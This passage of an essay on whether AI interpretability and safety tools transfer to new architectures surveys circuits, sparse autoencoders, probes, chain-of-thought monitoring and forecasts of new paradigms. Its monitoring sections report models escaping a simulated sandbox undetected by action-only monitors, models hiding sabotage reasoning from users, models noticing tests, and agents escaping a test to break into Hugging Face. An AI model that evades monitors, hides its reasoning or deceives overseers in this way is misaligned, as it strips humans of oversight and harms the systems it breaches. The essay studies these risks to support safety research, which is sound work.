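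In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI published a study of InceptionV1, a convolutional network that Google had built in 2014 to classify photographs. To find out what a unit responded to, they started from random pixels and adjusted them in small steps until the unit responded strongly. The resulting pictures showed curves at particular angles, parts of cars, or dogs' heads. They also examined the weights between units. One car detector took its input from window detectors in the upper part of its patch of the image and wheel detectors in the lower part. Olah's team called a connected group like this a circuit.

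Language models required new tools. Researchers can search for the image that most excites a unit by gradually adjusting pixels, but they can't search for text this way because it consists of separate words. Transformers also have attention heads, which have no counterpart in InceptionV1. Olah's group, by then at Anthropic, published a mathematical account of attention heads in December 2021.

In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described induction heads. Suppose a text mentions "Ms Okafor" and later contains "Ms" again. An early head stores with each word the word before it, so "Ms" is stored with "Okafor". When the model reaches the second "Ms", a later head finds the word stored with "Ms" and copies it, so the model predicts "Okafor". Olsson's team argued that such heads may account for much of what language models learn from their prompts.

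The general method stayed the same. Researchers still looked for features, traced the connections between them, and tested explanations by changing an activation (a number inside the running network) and watching the output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces this kind of work to the early 1990s, when researchers extracted explicit rules from recurrent networks. In 2015, other researchers found single units in recurrent networks that kept track of quotation marks or the length of a line. Wentworth's remark that Olah's team restarted from almost nothing is about right for the team's catalogue of circuits, but the team kept more of its methods than the remark suggests.

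### Transformer tools on recurrent networks

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) ran a more direct test in the opposite direction. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, they applied three tools made for transformers to Mamba and RWKV, two newer recurrent designs that keep a fixed-size memory as they process text. Their closest comparison was between a Mamba model with 2.8 billion weights and BTLM, a transformer of similar size trained on the same text collection.

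The first tool was steering. The researchers took the model's average activations on answers that showed a behaviour, such as agreeing to let people change it, and subtracted the average on answers that didn't. Adding the difference to the activations during use should make the behaviour more likely. Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in the transformer, and had little or no effect on several behaviours, including flattery and refusal. Recurrent networks also have a memory that the researchers could steer directly. Steering both the memory and the activations worked slightly better than steering the activations alone.

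The second tool, the tuned lens, shows what a model would predict if it stopped partway through its layers. It relies on residual connections:

$$h_{\ell+1}=h_\ell+F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

Each layer $\ell$ adds a correction $F_\ell$ to the vector $h_\ell$ it receives, so a vector from the middle of the network is a rough version of the final one. A small learned adjustment turns this middle vector into a prediction of the next word. In the recurrent networks, as in transformers, these predictions improved steadily from layer to layer.

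The lens carried over because Mamba and RWKV also have residual connections. Kimi K3 instead connects its layers through attention over the outputs of earlier layers, so the lens might need more adjustment for K3 than for Mamba, even though K3 still uses some ordinary attention.

The third tool was a set of probes, simple classifiers trained to detect a piece of information in a model's activations. Paulo and colleagues trained models to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentioned Bob. They trained the probes on easy questions with Alice and tested them on hard questions with Bob. The table gives the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

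| Probe | Mamba | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between average activations | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The probes could often recover the right answer when the model gave a wrong one. They did slightly better on Mamba, while a related method for detecting unusual model behavior did slightly worse. These results are averages, and scores varied widely between tasks. The best probe scored 0.98 on judging whether a text was positive or negative, but 0.49 on a type of arithmetic.

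Contrast-consistent search, the method on Pope's list that looks for yes-or-no beliefs without labelled answers, carried over to the new architecture along with its main weakness. Its score fell to 0.54 on both networks when the researchers trained it on all the contexts together. Pope's exception therefore seems too broad if it covers every method that looks inside a network.

Paulo and colleagues didn't try to trace circuits, which depend more on the architecture. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) traced one for a task that researchers had already analysed in GPT-2. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". GPT-2 does this with 26 attention heads, some of which copy the right name to the end. In Mamba, which has no attention heads, the study found that one layer was a bottleneck and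 that it shifted each name forward by one position and stored it in memory. The researchers could adapt their method for finding circuits, but they couldn't use the GPT-2 circuit to explain how Mamba does the task.

Smaller design changes can also make models harder to interpret. In a mixture-of-experts model, changing one activation can make later layers choose different experts, so it is hard to tell which effects come from the activation itself. The number of possible expert selections also grows quickly, from 28 in a layer that uses 2 of 8 experts to about 400 trillion in one that uses 8 of 256. Diffusion language models pose a different problem. As Barez and colleagues point out, many studies judge a model by its next word, such as "yes" or "no" to a harmful request, but a diffusion model fills in several words at once.

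### Sparse autoencoders on other designs

Single units are often hard to interpret because they respond to unrelated things. One unit in InceptionV1 responded to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because networks store more features than they have units, so features have to share units.

A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to separate them. It learns a large dictionary of directions and describes each vector of activations as a sum of only a few. Training minimises the average of

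$$\|h-Dz\|^2+\lambda\sum_i|z_i|$$

where $h$ is the vector of activations, the columns of $D$ are the dictionary's directions, and $z$ holds the amount of each one. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using too much of the dictionary.

Suppose the activations are (1.2, 1.6), and the dictionary contains (1, 0) for San Francisco, (0, 1) for bridges and (0.6, 0.8) for the Golden Gate Bridge. The autoencoder could use 1.2 of the first direction and 1.6 of the second, a total of 2.8, or just 2 of the third. Both reproduce the activations exactly, but the penalty is smaller for using the third direction. Researchers, or another language model, work out the labels from the inputs that activate each direction most. In 2024 Anthropic extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet this way, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge.

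The formula for a sparse autoencoder does not refer to attention, so researchers can train one on the activations of any network. In 2024 Liv Gorton applied the method to InceptionV1 and found curve detectors that earlier studies of single units had missed. The same year Junxuan Wang and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on a transformer and a Mamba model, and found that most features in one had a close match in the other. Mamba also had a counterpart to the transformer's induction heads, but it stored information about each word one position late.

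Berk Tinaz and colleagues applied the method to Stable Diffusion in 2025. They could use the features active in the first denoising step to predict roughly where objects would appear in the finished picture. Changing features early altered the layout, changing them midway altered the style, and changing them late altered only fine texture. This agrees with what Ho, Jain and Abbeel observed from the images alone in 2020, when broad shapes appeared before details.

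In 2025, Bear Häon and colleagues used a related method on two robot-control models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. They found internal directions linked to how fast and which way a robot moves, and could change how a robot arm moved by strengthening them. Both models are built on transformers, so this tested a new kind of output more than a new architecture.

A sparse autoencoder transfers easily partly because it will return a dictionary for almost any set of vectors. Barez and colleagues warn that it can reproduce the activations well without capturing how the network computes them, and that a feature with a sensible label may have no effect on the output. Researchers have to check for both problems again on each new design, and they have done much less of this outside transformers.

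### Whether different networks learn the same things

These tools might carry over if different networks trained on similar tasks end up with similar internals. Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak version of this hypothesis, in which networks arrive at similar algorithms, from a strong one, in which they also represent information the same way. If the strong version is true, knowledge about one network should help researchers understand the next. If only the weak version is true, they can reuse general ideas but must work out the details again for each network.

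The weak version is fairly well supported. Olah's team found similar curve detectors in several image networks, including AlexNet, and Mamba's version of induction heads is another example.

The best-known argument for the strong version comes from Minyoung Huh and colleagues, who compared image networks with language models in 2024. For each photograph, they listed the most similar photographs according to an image network and the captions most similar to its own according to a language model, then measured how much the two lists overlapped. The overlap grew as the language models got better, although these had learned from text alone. But it reached only about 0.16, where 1 would mean identical lists. With ten entries per list, that is fewer than two in common, though far more than chance would give among a thousand pictures. Barez and colleagues cite later studies that found such results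 fragile.

Experiments on small networks also count against the strong version. In 2023 Bilal Chughtai and colleagues trained networks on group operations, a generalisation of arithmetic. The networks used the same general kind of algorithm but learned different pieces of it. Two later teams argued that the description of the algorithm was incomplete. Experts can disagree about how a tiny network does one mathematical task, so a claim that two large models work alike needs careful checking.

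Similar internals might also come from similar training data, since most language models learn from the same web. AlphaZero helps test this because it learned chess without human data. Thomas McGrath and colleagues at DeepMind and Google, working with former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, trained probes to predict human chess concepts from its activations. The probes could predict many of them, including which side has more material and whether a king is in danger. The rules and goal of chess were apparently enough to produce these concepts.

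A probe detects only the concepts its designers test for, though. In 2023 Lisa Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero for concepts missing from human games. They turned some of these concepts into puzzles for four grandmasters, who all got better at finding AlphaZero's moves after studying its solutions. A network can therefore share many of our concepts and still use others that nobody has thought to test for. Detecting information in a network also doesn't prove that the network uses it.

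### What the chain of thought reveals

Reading a model's written reasoning requires none of these tools, but it depends on a design in which the reasoning passes through text. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025), a position paper by researchers from several competing AI companies, universities and institutes, called this kind of monitoring a new and fragile opportunity. A transformer can do only a limited number of steps in sequence before it writes a word, so on a hard enough problem it has to use the text as working memory. On easier problems, it may write out its intentions simply because training made that usual.

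They expected that reinforcement learning could make the text less readable, and that new architectures could make it unnecessary. They also accepted that monitors would miss some misbehaviour. They asked developers to measure how much the reasoning reveals, and to consider the effect on monitoring when choosing how to build a model. Some developers now publish such measurements. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a chapter of nearly 30 pages on monitorability.

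The first measurements were encouraging. In December 2025, Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a monitor generally did much better when it could read a model's reasoning than when it saw only the actions and answers, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models were poor at following instructions about what to write in their reasoning. A model with little control would find it hard to keep a plan out of its reasoning.

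By November the outlook for monitoring models' reasoning was worse. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied how well models reason without writing anything down and how well they can control what they write, both indirect signs that a model may be hard to monitor. Models that were better at predicting text also reasoned better without written working, as did models with certain architectural changes. Reinforcement learning and training on model-written data could increase models' control over what they wrote. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor.

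So a developer could lose chain-of-thought monitoring without changing the design, because a bigger or better-trained model of the same kind may need to write out less of its reasoning. This makes chain-of-thought monitoring a harder case for Pope's argument than RLHF.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reached a similar conclusion in December 2026. Its technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), says that many of the properties that monitoring relies on are weakening, some faster than expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written working that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with at most about 6 minutes for the earlier models AISI tested. Recent models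 were also better at leaving out particular content when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI had no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

Another experiment shows that models can sometimes evade monitors that can't read their reasoning. Models tried to get out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can do, while a monitor checked only their actions. With the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. But Mythos refused to try in 64% of its runs, so undetected escapes made up only about 16% of all its runs. The model was also a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the cases that needed the most complicated actions, and AISI still considers monitoring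 useful, particularly for misbehaviour that takes long reasoning.

Earlier tests by AISI show why reading a model's reasoning is useful. In some runs, a model had already reasoned about sabotage and then continued with it. Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning didn't match what it told the user in 65% of these cases, compared with 5–8% for two older Claude models. Someone who read only the model's reports would have thought its work was harmless. AISI doesn't know what caused the difference.

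### Models that notice tests

Written reasoning also shows that models often suspect they are being tested. In 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told about a monitor.

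The 96% limits what we can conclude from the test results, but it doesn't make them worthless, because a model can consider a possibility without believing it or acting on it. If a model behaves well in all of 1,000 independent runs, we can be 95% confident that it misbehaves less than about 0.3% of the time in such situations. But if it suspected a test in 960 of them, only 40 runs show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one. Good behaviour in those 40 rules out only misbehaviour rates above about 7%. The true number of runs without suspicion may be even smaller, because a model that reasons well without writing may not write its suspicion down.

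More realistic tests help. In AISI's simulation of a coding agent working inside an AI company, models considered the possibility of a test much less often than in a widely used testing program. Interpretability can also help. In 2025 Anthropic found internal directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that tracked whether a situation seemed artificial. When researchers suppressed some of these, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in tests, which suggests that detecting artificial situations had been improving its results. Researchers can use interpretability in this way without understanding the whole network.

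### Reasoning in internal numbers

A model can also reason over many steps without writing words. In December 2024, Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta published a method called Coconut, which they tested on GPT-2. As in the earlier example of 17 × 24, the model takes its final vector as its next input for several steps and writes words only for the answer.

On a set of logic puzzles that required planning, Coconut was right 97.0% of the time, compared with 77.5% for the same model with a written chain of thought. It did worse on grade-school mathematics, scoring 34.1% compared with 42.9%. It used far fewer steps on both, so developers could have a commercial reason to adopt something similar if the method works as well on large models.

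A vector can also carry much more information than a token. GPT-2 chooses each token from a list of about 50,000, so one token carries at most 16 bits. Its vectors have 768 entries, or 12,288 bits at 16 bits per entry. The model won't use all of that capacity, but a monitor that reads text would miss whatever information the vectors do carry.

Monitors could still check the model's actions and final answer, but they would lose any plan or doubt the model would have written down along the way. Investigators would also lose much of their evidence after an accident. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Henry (2026) notes in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that outside investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. The investigators found small falsified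 passages in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, so even written records need checking. OpenAI said that its current monitoring of written reasoning, which wasn't running at the time, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

Interpretability might replace some of what monitors lost. Hao and colleagues gave their model a problem about someone who runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. When they translated its first internal step into words, the most likely results included "180" and "9", which are 3 × 60 and 3 × 3. The model seemed to be keeping two ways of starting the calculation open. Their method used the same basic idea as the tuned lens, which had already carried over from transformers to recurrent networks.

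Reading one step of a school problem is much easier than following an agent through hours of work. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, as quoted by Henry, wrote that most existing techniques struggle with large models that act in complex environments and reason at length. Developers now rely on written reasoning most for those systems.

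## Whether the next advance will resemble the past ones

Researchers have tried their safety techniques almost entirely on deep neural networks trained by gradient descent, and mostly on ones that learned from human text or pictures. Pope's third premise, that future advances will resemble past ones, could be false if the next powerful system learns in some other way. Several well-known researchers expect it to, though they disagree about how different its way of learning will be.

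### Byrnes's case for a brain-like successor

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, expects the largest break from past advances. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) he argues that language models lack a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that the human brain has. He thinks that however much training they get, they will never be able to found a company and grow it to a billion dollars of yearly revenue without help from another kind of mind, as people can. His main evidence is the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he regards as one learning algorithm repeated across about 100 million similar units. The instructions for the whole brain fit in the genome, and people invented farming and rockets with the same brain design that evolved on the African savannah.

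Byrnes thinks somebody will eventually discover this algorithm and that it will need so little computation that one gaming GPU might be enough to train a human-level system from scratch. That would be less than a thousandth of the computation that developers were using for language models in 2022. He guesses that it would then take 0 to 30 person-years of research to get from the first impressive results to superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than people at nearly everything. He says that *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario about language models, puts the same step at millions of person-years.

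He also expects the new system to be more dangerous, because it would learn mainly through reinforcement learning and planning. A language model gets most of its ability from imitating people. Asked to answer a grieving customer, it tends to write what a considerate person would write. An agent that had learned only from rewards would write whatever it expected to bring the most reward, and would be considerate only to the extent that this increased its reward. If Byrnes is right, RLHF has worked on language models partly because pretraining gave it a good starting point, so its success there is weaker evidence that it would work on an agent without one.

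*Foom & Doom 1* answers the objection that someone would already have found such a powerful algorithm. It cites simple inventions that came surprisingly late, such as wheels on suitcases, and the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem that had stayed unsolved despite a million-dollar prize. 虎嗅网's *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude has since proved the hypothesis and released about 17 million lines of computer-checkable code. The problem did stay open for more than 160 years, as Byrnes's argument requires, but a language model helped to solve it, and he had expected such models to struggle most with work that no human has done before. Mathematics does allow automatic checks, though, and founding a company doesn't. In early 2026 Byrnes said he no longer predicted a "plateau", since language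 models could keep improving in some respects, as chess programs do, and still never match people in others.

The argument from the genome is weaker than it looks, because a learning algorithm with a short description can still need a lot of computation. The code that trains a transformer is short, but the training takes tens of thousands of chips. New components have also tended to start out weak. Diffusion models took five years and several borrowed parts to produce good images, and the transformer's advantage over recurrent networks was modest until budgets grew. AlphaGo Zero fits Byrnes's view better, since it went from random play to far beyond human strength in days. But it followed two years of work on its predecessors and used a great deal of hardware.

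Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, replied to Byrnes that he gave about a 3% chance to the full scenario, in which a small team with fewer than 32 high-end chips or their equivalent goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks. He thought the huge investment in AI was evidence against the scenario, because such investment was about twice as likely on a gradual path. Evidence of that strength would lower someone's confidence in Byrnes's view only from 90% to 82%.

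Greenblatt was less dismissive of new methods in general. He put the chance of a sudden jump equal to at least two years of ordinary progress at about 10% before AI can fully automate AI research, and about 20% before superintelligence. If human-level AI arrives before 2035, he thought there was a 65% chance that language models would be the main route to automating AI research. But he guessed there was only about a 30% chance that superintelligence would come from scaled-up language models, though he said he was confused about this. So even a critic of Byrnes thought superintelligence would probably need something else. Another commenter expected any new paradigm to start out poor at its distinctive skills, such as learning on the job, and to improve gradually, which would give safety researchers time to adapt.

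### What LeCun, Sutskever, and Silver and Sutton think is missing

Yann LeCun, whose group trained the postcode-reading network of 1989, says that language models lack an understanding of the physical world, lasting memory, reasoning and planning. His proposal, set out in 2022, is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). It predicts a summary of what will happen next instead of every detail:

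$$L=\bigl\|P(E(x),a)-E'(y)\bigr\|$$

The encoder $E$ turns the present scene $x$ into a vector, and the predictor $P$ uses that vector and an action $a$ to predict the vector of a later scene $y$. A slowly updated copy of the encoder, $E'$, computes the target vector from $y$. A car's planner must predict where the lorry ahead will be in two seconds, but not how the leaves behind it will move, and vectors that summarise the scene can omit the leaves. To choose what to do, the program predicts the results of several series of actions and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to its goal. In 2025 LeCun's colleagues at Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings, after which it could plan how robot arms should pick up and move objects in unfamiliar laboratories. LeCun left Meta around the end of that year and founded AMI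 Labs to build such world models.

Ilya Sutskever, who helped build AlexNet, AlphaGo and the GPT models, said in November 2025 that AI was returning from an age of scaling to an age of research. He thinks current models lack reliable generalization. He compared them to a student who has practised programming contests for 10,000 hours and wins them, but has worse judgement elsewhere than a talented student who practised for 100 hours. His company, Safe Superintelligence, was founded in 2024 and has kept its method secret.

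David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Rich Sutton argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that human data is running out as a source of progress. They want agents that learn over months or years from the results of their own actions, with rewards that come from the world instead of a person's opinion of an answer. A health assistant, for example, could learn from a user's sleep and heart rate. Their example of a first step is AlphaProof, which started from about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more by trial and error. Silver has since left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to build such agents. Sutton has been developing OaK, a design for an agent that learns new skills and a model of its world throughout its life.

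The test for whether these proposals count as recombinations is the same as for AlexNet. A component is old if somebody has already used it in a working system.

| Proposal | Main parts | Recombination? | What could stop working |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Paired encoders (1993), prediction of summaries (by 2018), planning with a learned model (1990s) | Yes | Reading the chain of thought, because plans are vectors |
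| Silver and Sutton | Learning from rewards and self-generated data (1950s), learned world models (1990s) | Mostly, though years of real-world experience would be a new kind of data | Human ratings of answers, and readable reasoning |
| Sutskever | Undisclosed | Unknown | Unknown |
| Byrnes | Reinforcement learning and planning (old), the cortex's learning algorithm (undiscovered) | No | Perhaps anything that relies on imitation of people |

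LeCun's proposal passes most easily, yet it would remove the written reasoning that monitors read. Silver and Sutton themselves warn that systems may be harder to interpret if they move away from human data and human ways of thinking. So even if Premise 3 is true of a future system's parts, it may not help safety researchers much. As a substitute, LeCun proposes building safety limits into the planner's goal. Those limits would have to be defined using the model's summaries, so they would work only as well as the summaries capture what counts as harm.

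### Alexander's family tree and the waiting time

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten asks how new a paradigm human-level AI would need, and arranges AI systems in a family tree, like species. All current chatbots share a recent common ancestor, the transformer of 2017. Deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, is an older ancestor, and neural networks go back to the 1950s. If LeCun is right, the first human-level AI will descend from deep learning but not from the transformer. Alexander thinks it will almost certainly use neural networks, since the brain is one.

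The tree also gives a rough idea of which safety techniques would carry over. A system that shares only deep learning with today's models would, like Mamba, have weights to adjust and activations to probe but no attention heads. A system that branched off earlier might not learn by gradient descent.

Alexander estimates how long a new branch will take with a rule known as Lindy's Law, under which something that has lasted for $a$ years will probably last about $a$ more. The rule follows from a simple assumption. Suppose the transformer's whole period as the latest big advance lasts $T$ years, and we are looking at a random moment within it. The fraction that has passed, $F=a/T$, is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. More than $x$ years remain if $T>a+x$, which means $F<a/(a+x)$, so

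$$P(\text{more than }x\text{ years remain})=\frac{a}{a+x}$$

The median is $x=a$, where $a/(a+x)=1/2$. At the lower quartile there is a 25% chance that the wait is already over, so $a/(a+x)=3/4$ and $x=a/3$. The upper quartile is $3a$.

| Next advance as big as | Age in 2026 | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The transformer | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
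| Deep learning | 16 years | 5.3 years | 16 years | 48 years |

Alexander concludes from this that even people who think language models are a dead end should give a 25% chance that the necessary advance will happen within three to five years, so they can't use the need for a new paradigm as a reason not to worry.

The derivation assumes that we know nothing else about how long such periods last, but we do know something, and using it mainly shortens the long waits. If big advances arrive at a known, steady rate of one every nine years, the time since the last one doesn't affect the wait for the next. The lower quartile is then $9\ln(4/3)\approx2.6$ years and the median $9\ln2\approx6.2$, close to Alexander's figures, but the upper quartile falls from 27 years to 12.5. His argument depends only on the lower quartile, so this change has little effect on it.

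The estimate is more sensitive to which events we count. Alexander's own tree includes chain of thought and extra computation at the time of use, which he dates to 2024. Starting from that date would give a median of two years and a lower quartile of eight months. Counting only advances as large as deep learning gives a median of 16 years. We cannot calculate how large an advance human-level AI requires.

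It may also require more than one. The formula above holds as well if advances come at a steady but unknown rate and one has arrived in the last $a$ years (with no earlier opinion about the rate). In that case the chance of at least two advances within $x$ years is

$$\left(\frac{x}{a+x}\right)^2$$

The chance of getting two required advances is 6% within three years, compared with 25% for a single advance, and 25% within nine years, compared with 50%. A sceptic who thinks that language models lack two separate things, such as long-term memory and an understanding of physics, can therefore expect a considerably longer wait.

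Alexander also raises the possible problem that easy discoveries come first. He replies that fields also attract more researchers, and that the two effects have roughly cancelled out. If they didn't cancel, and advances came in proportion to total research effort, growth in that effort would matter a great deal. If effort grows by 20% a year, applying the same rule to effort instead of years gives a median wait of 3.2 years for another advance like the transformer, and a lower quartile of 1.3 years.

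*New Paradigms Won't Save You* adds that a new paradigm could reach full strength quickly. Getting from the transformer to ChatGPT took five years, mostly because companies had to scale up, and the data centres now exist. Alexander also thinks companies won't risk a new paradigm until scaling language models stops working, and will then try proposals they already have, so progress will continue from about where it left off. The history only partly supports this, because no crisis preceded AlexNet, and recurrent networks were still improving when Google's researchers replaced them with the transformer. If he is right about the speed, safety researchers would have months to retune their techniques, rather than the years they had with the transformer.

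### The acceleration of 2026

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki records how well the company's base models predict text. He argues that most modern AI techniques only harness the intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a huge amount of data. This is close to the view that advances since GPT-3 have been new arrangements around an old method.

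His measure is log-perplexity, the pretraining loss. It averages $-\ln p$ over a test text, where $p$ is the probability the model gives each correct token. OpenAI used part of its own code as the test text. According to 虎嗅网, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. At about 0.76, the models began to produce a steady stream of new results on open mathematical problems. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct next token, so a small improvement in prediction accompanied a very large improvement in ability.

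Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the pretraining losses of 13 OpenAI models. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. A summary on the Swedish news site Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. Under measured power laws, each tenfold increase in computation lowers the loss by less than the last, so the decline should have slowed if computing budgets grew steadily.

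One explanation is that AI has begun to find better ways to train AI. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, proposes instead that OpenAI, after failing to scale up pretraining for about two years, fixed the problems, applied two years of ordinary human research at once, and used computing power that had built up in the meantime. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, likewise notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and such a long flat stretch makes any recovery look steep. He also reports philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the trend is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, although OpenAI admits that its test text was small.

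In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) would like to see the same chart with computation on the horizontal axis, which would help separate the effect of better methods from that of more computation. He also suggests that some gains come from unglamorous work, such as deciding how much code to include in the training data. OpenAI tested its models on code, so a change like that could lower this loss without any new idea.

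Pretraining also accounts for only part of the progress in capabilities. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve and pointed out that loss doesn't depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Conversely, two such indexes show no break in early 2026 to match the break in loss, according to Techkoll. METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use a longer answer, so that the two kinds of progress needn't move together.

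Open-weight models allow a rough estimate of how much progress comes from outside pretraining. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared reasoning models whose base models predict text equally well. Their capability scores still rose over time, about half as fast as those of the best open-weight models (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). The largest companies' closed models may differ.

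### Whether AI is finding new ideas

The evaluation organisation METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the findings. On well-defined tasks, Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and is 1.4 times if the analysis includes models from other companies.

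Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of progress would require much more than twice as much research. Progress comes from more computing power and from better methods, which Anthropic has called compute multipliers. Suppose each used to contribute one unit a year. If the total doubles to four while computing power still contributes one, methods must contribute three, which is three times their earlier rate. Finding better methods takes researchers' time and experiments. If the two matter equally, and the computing power for experiments stays the same, tripling the rate takes $3^2=9$ times as much research labour. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because improvements get harder to find. Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about twelve.

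None of this shows what kind of improvements they were, because a better learning-rate schedule and a new architecture both count as compute multipliers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. Companies have the most reason to hide the details that would show whether an improvement was a new component or a new combination of existing ones.

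Others doubt that AI caused the acceleration. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), points out that OpenAI's rate of progress on one capability index doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's doubled in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic's acceleration may come from the same advance, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, a year later. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that AI has increased the amount of research but agrees that some of the speed-up came from progress getting easier, for example through reinforcement learning. On this reading, part of the acceleration came from a recombination that researchers had already made in 2024.

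No public evidence shows whether the gains of 2026 come from new ideas or from faster recombination, though faster recombination would be enough to explain them. In Weitzman's model, progress depends mainly on how fast people can find good combinations, and thousands of AI agents could speed up that search. 虎嗅网 reports that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, contributed to insights about pretraining, and that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours without help in October, up from 23% in March. But agents that can solve old problems in mathematics might also find a new learning algorithm, and Pachocki thinks a burst of advances in training methods could begin as early as 2027.

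Safety would be easier to maintain under faster recombination than under a new paradigm, but it would still be difficult. If a decade's worth of small changes arrived in a year, developers would have a tenth of the time to notice which of them had broken a monitor.

### What would carry over to other kinds of AI

Wentworth responded to the prospect of a new paradigm by looking for general principles. In 2026 an alignment researcher who was planning to work on language models instead reviewed current safety research to see how much of it would be useful if the first AI able to take over the world were not a language model. The alternatives included systems that learn mostly by adding to a memory, hybrids of neural networks and hand-written logic, and agents that learn to pursue goals before they know much about the world. The researcher assumed that people could train the new system to do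 specific things, and that it wasn't vastly more intelligent than humans.

Much of the research would carry over directly. Tests of dangerous abilities need only a system's inputs and outputs, so developers could run them on any system and still use AI auditors to automate them. Researchers could also repeat many experiments. In one, a team trains a model to have a hidden goal and other teams try to discover it. In another, a model learns to cheat at programming tasks, and researchers check whether it starts to misbehave elsewhere. The results might differ for a new system, but researchers would already know what to ask and how to set up the experiments.

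According to the analysis, sparse autoencoders also have a fairly good chance of carrying over. Any general system stores far more knowledge than one task requires, so only a few of its features should be active at once, which makes them easier to study. If different systems also represent the world in similar ways, researchers might be able to translate a new system's activations into those of a language model they already understand. That depends on the strong version of the similarity hypothesis, for which the evidence is still fragile. Research on written reasoning would carry over least well, since a new system might not write out its reasoning.

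Tests that run on a new system could still give misleading results. A set of questions that reliably detects flattery in language models might predict nothing about a system that generalizes differently. Even running a test takes more care than the analysis allowed for, since one model in Çağatan and Zhao's grid games did better once they told it the aim.

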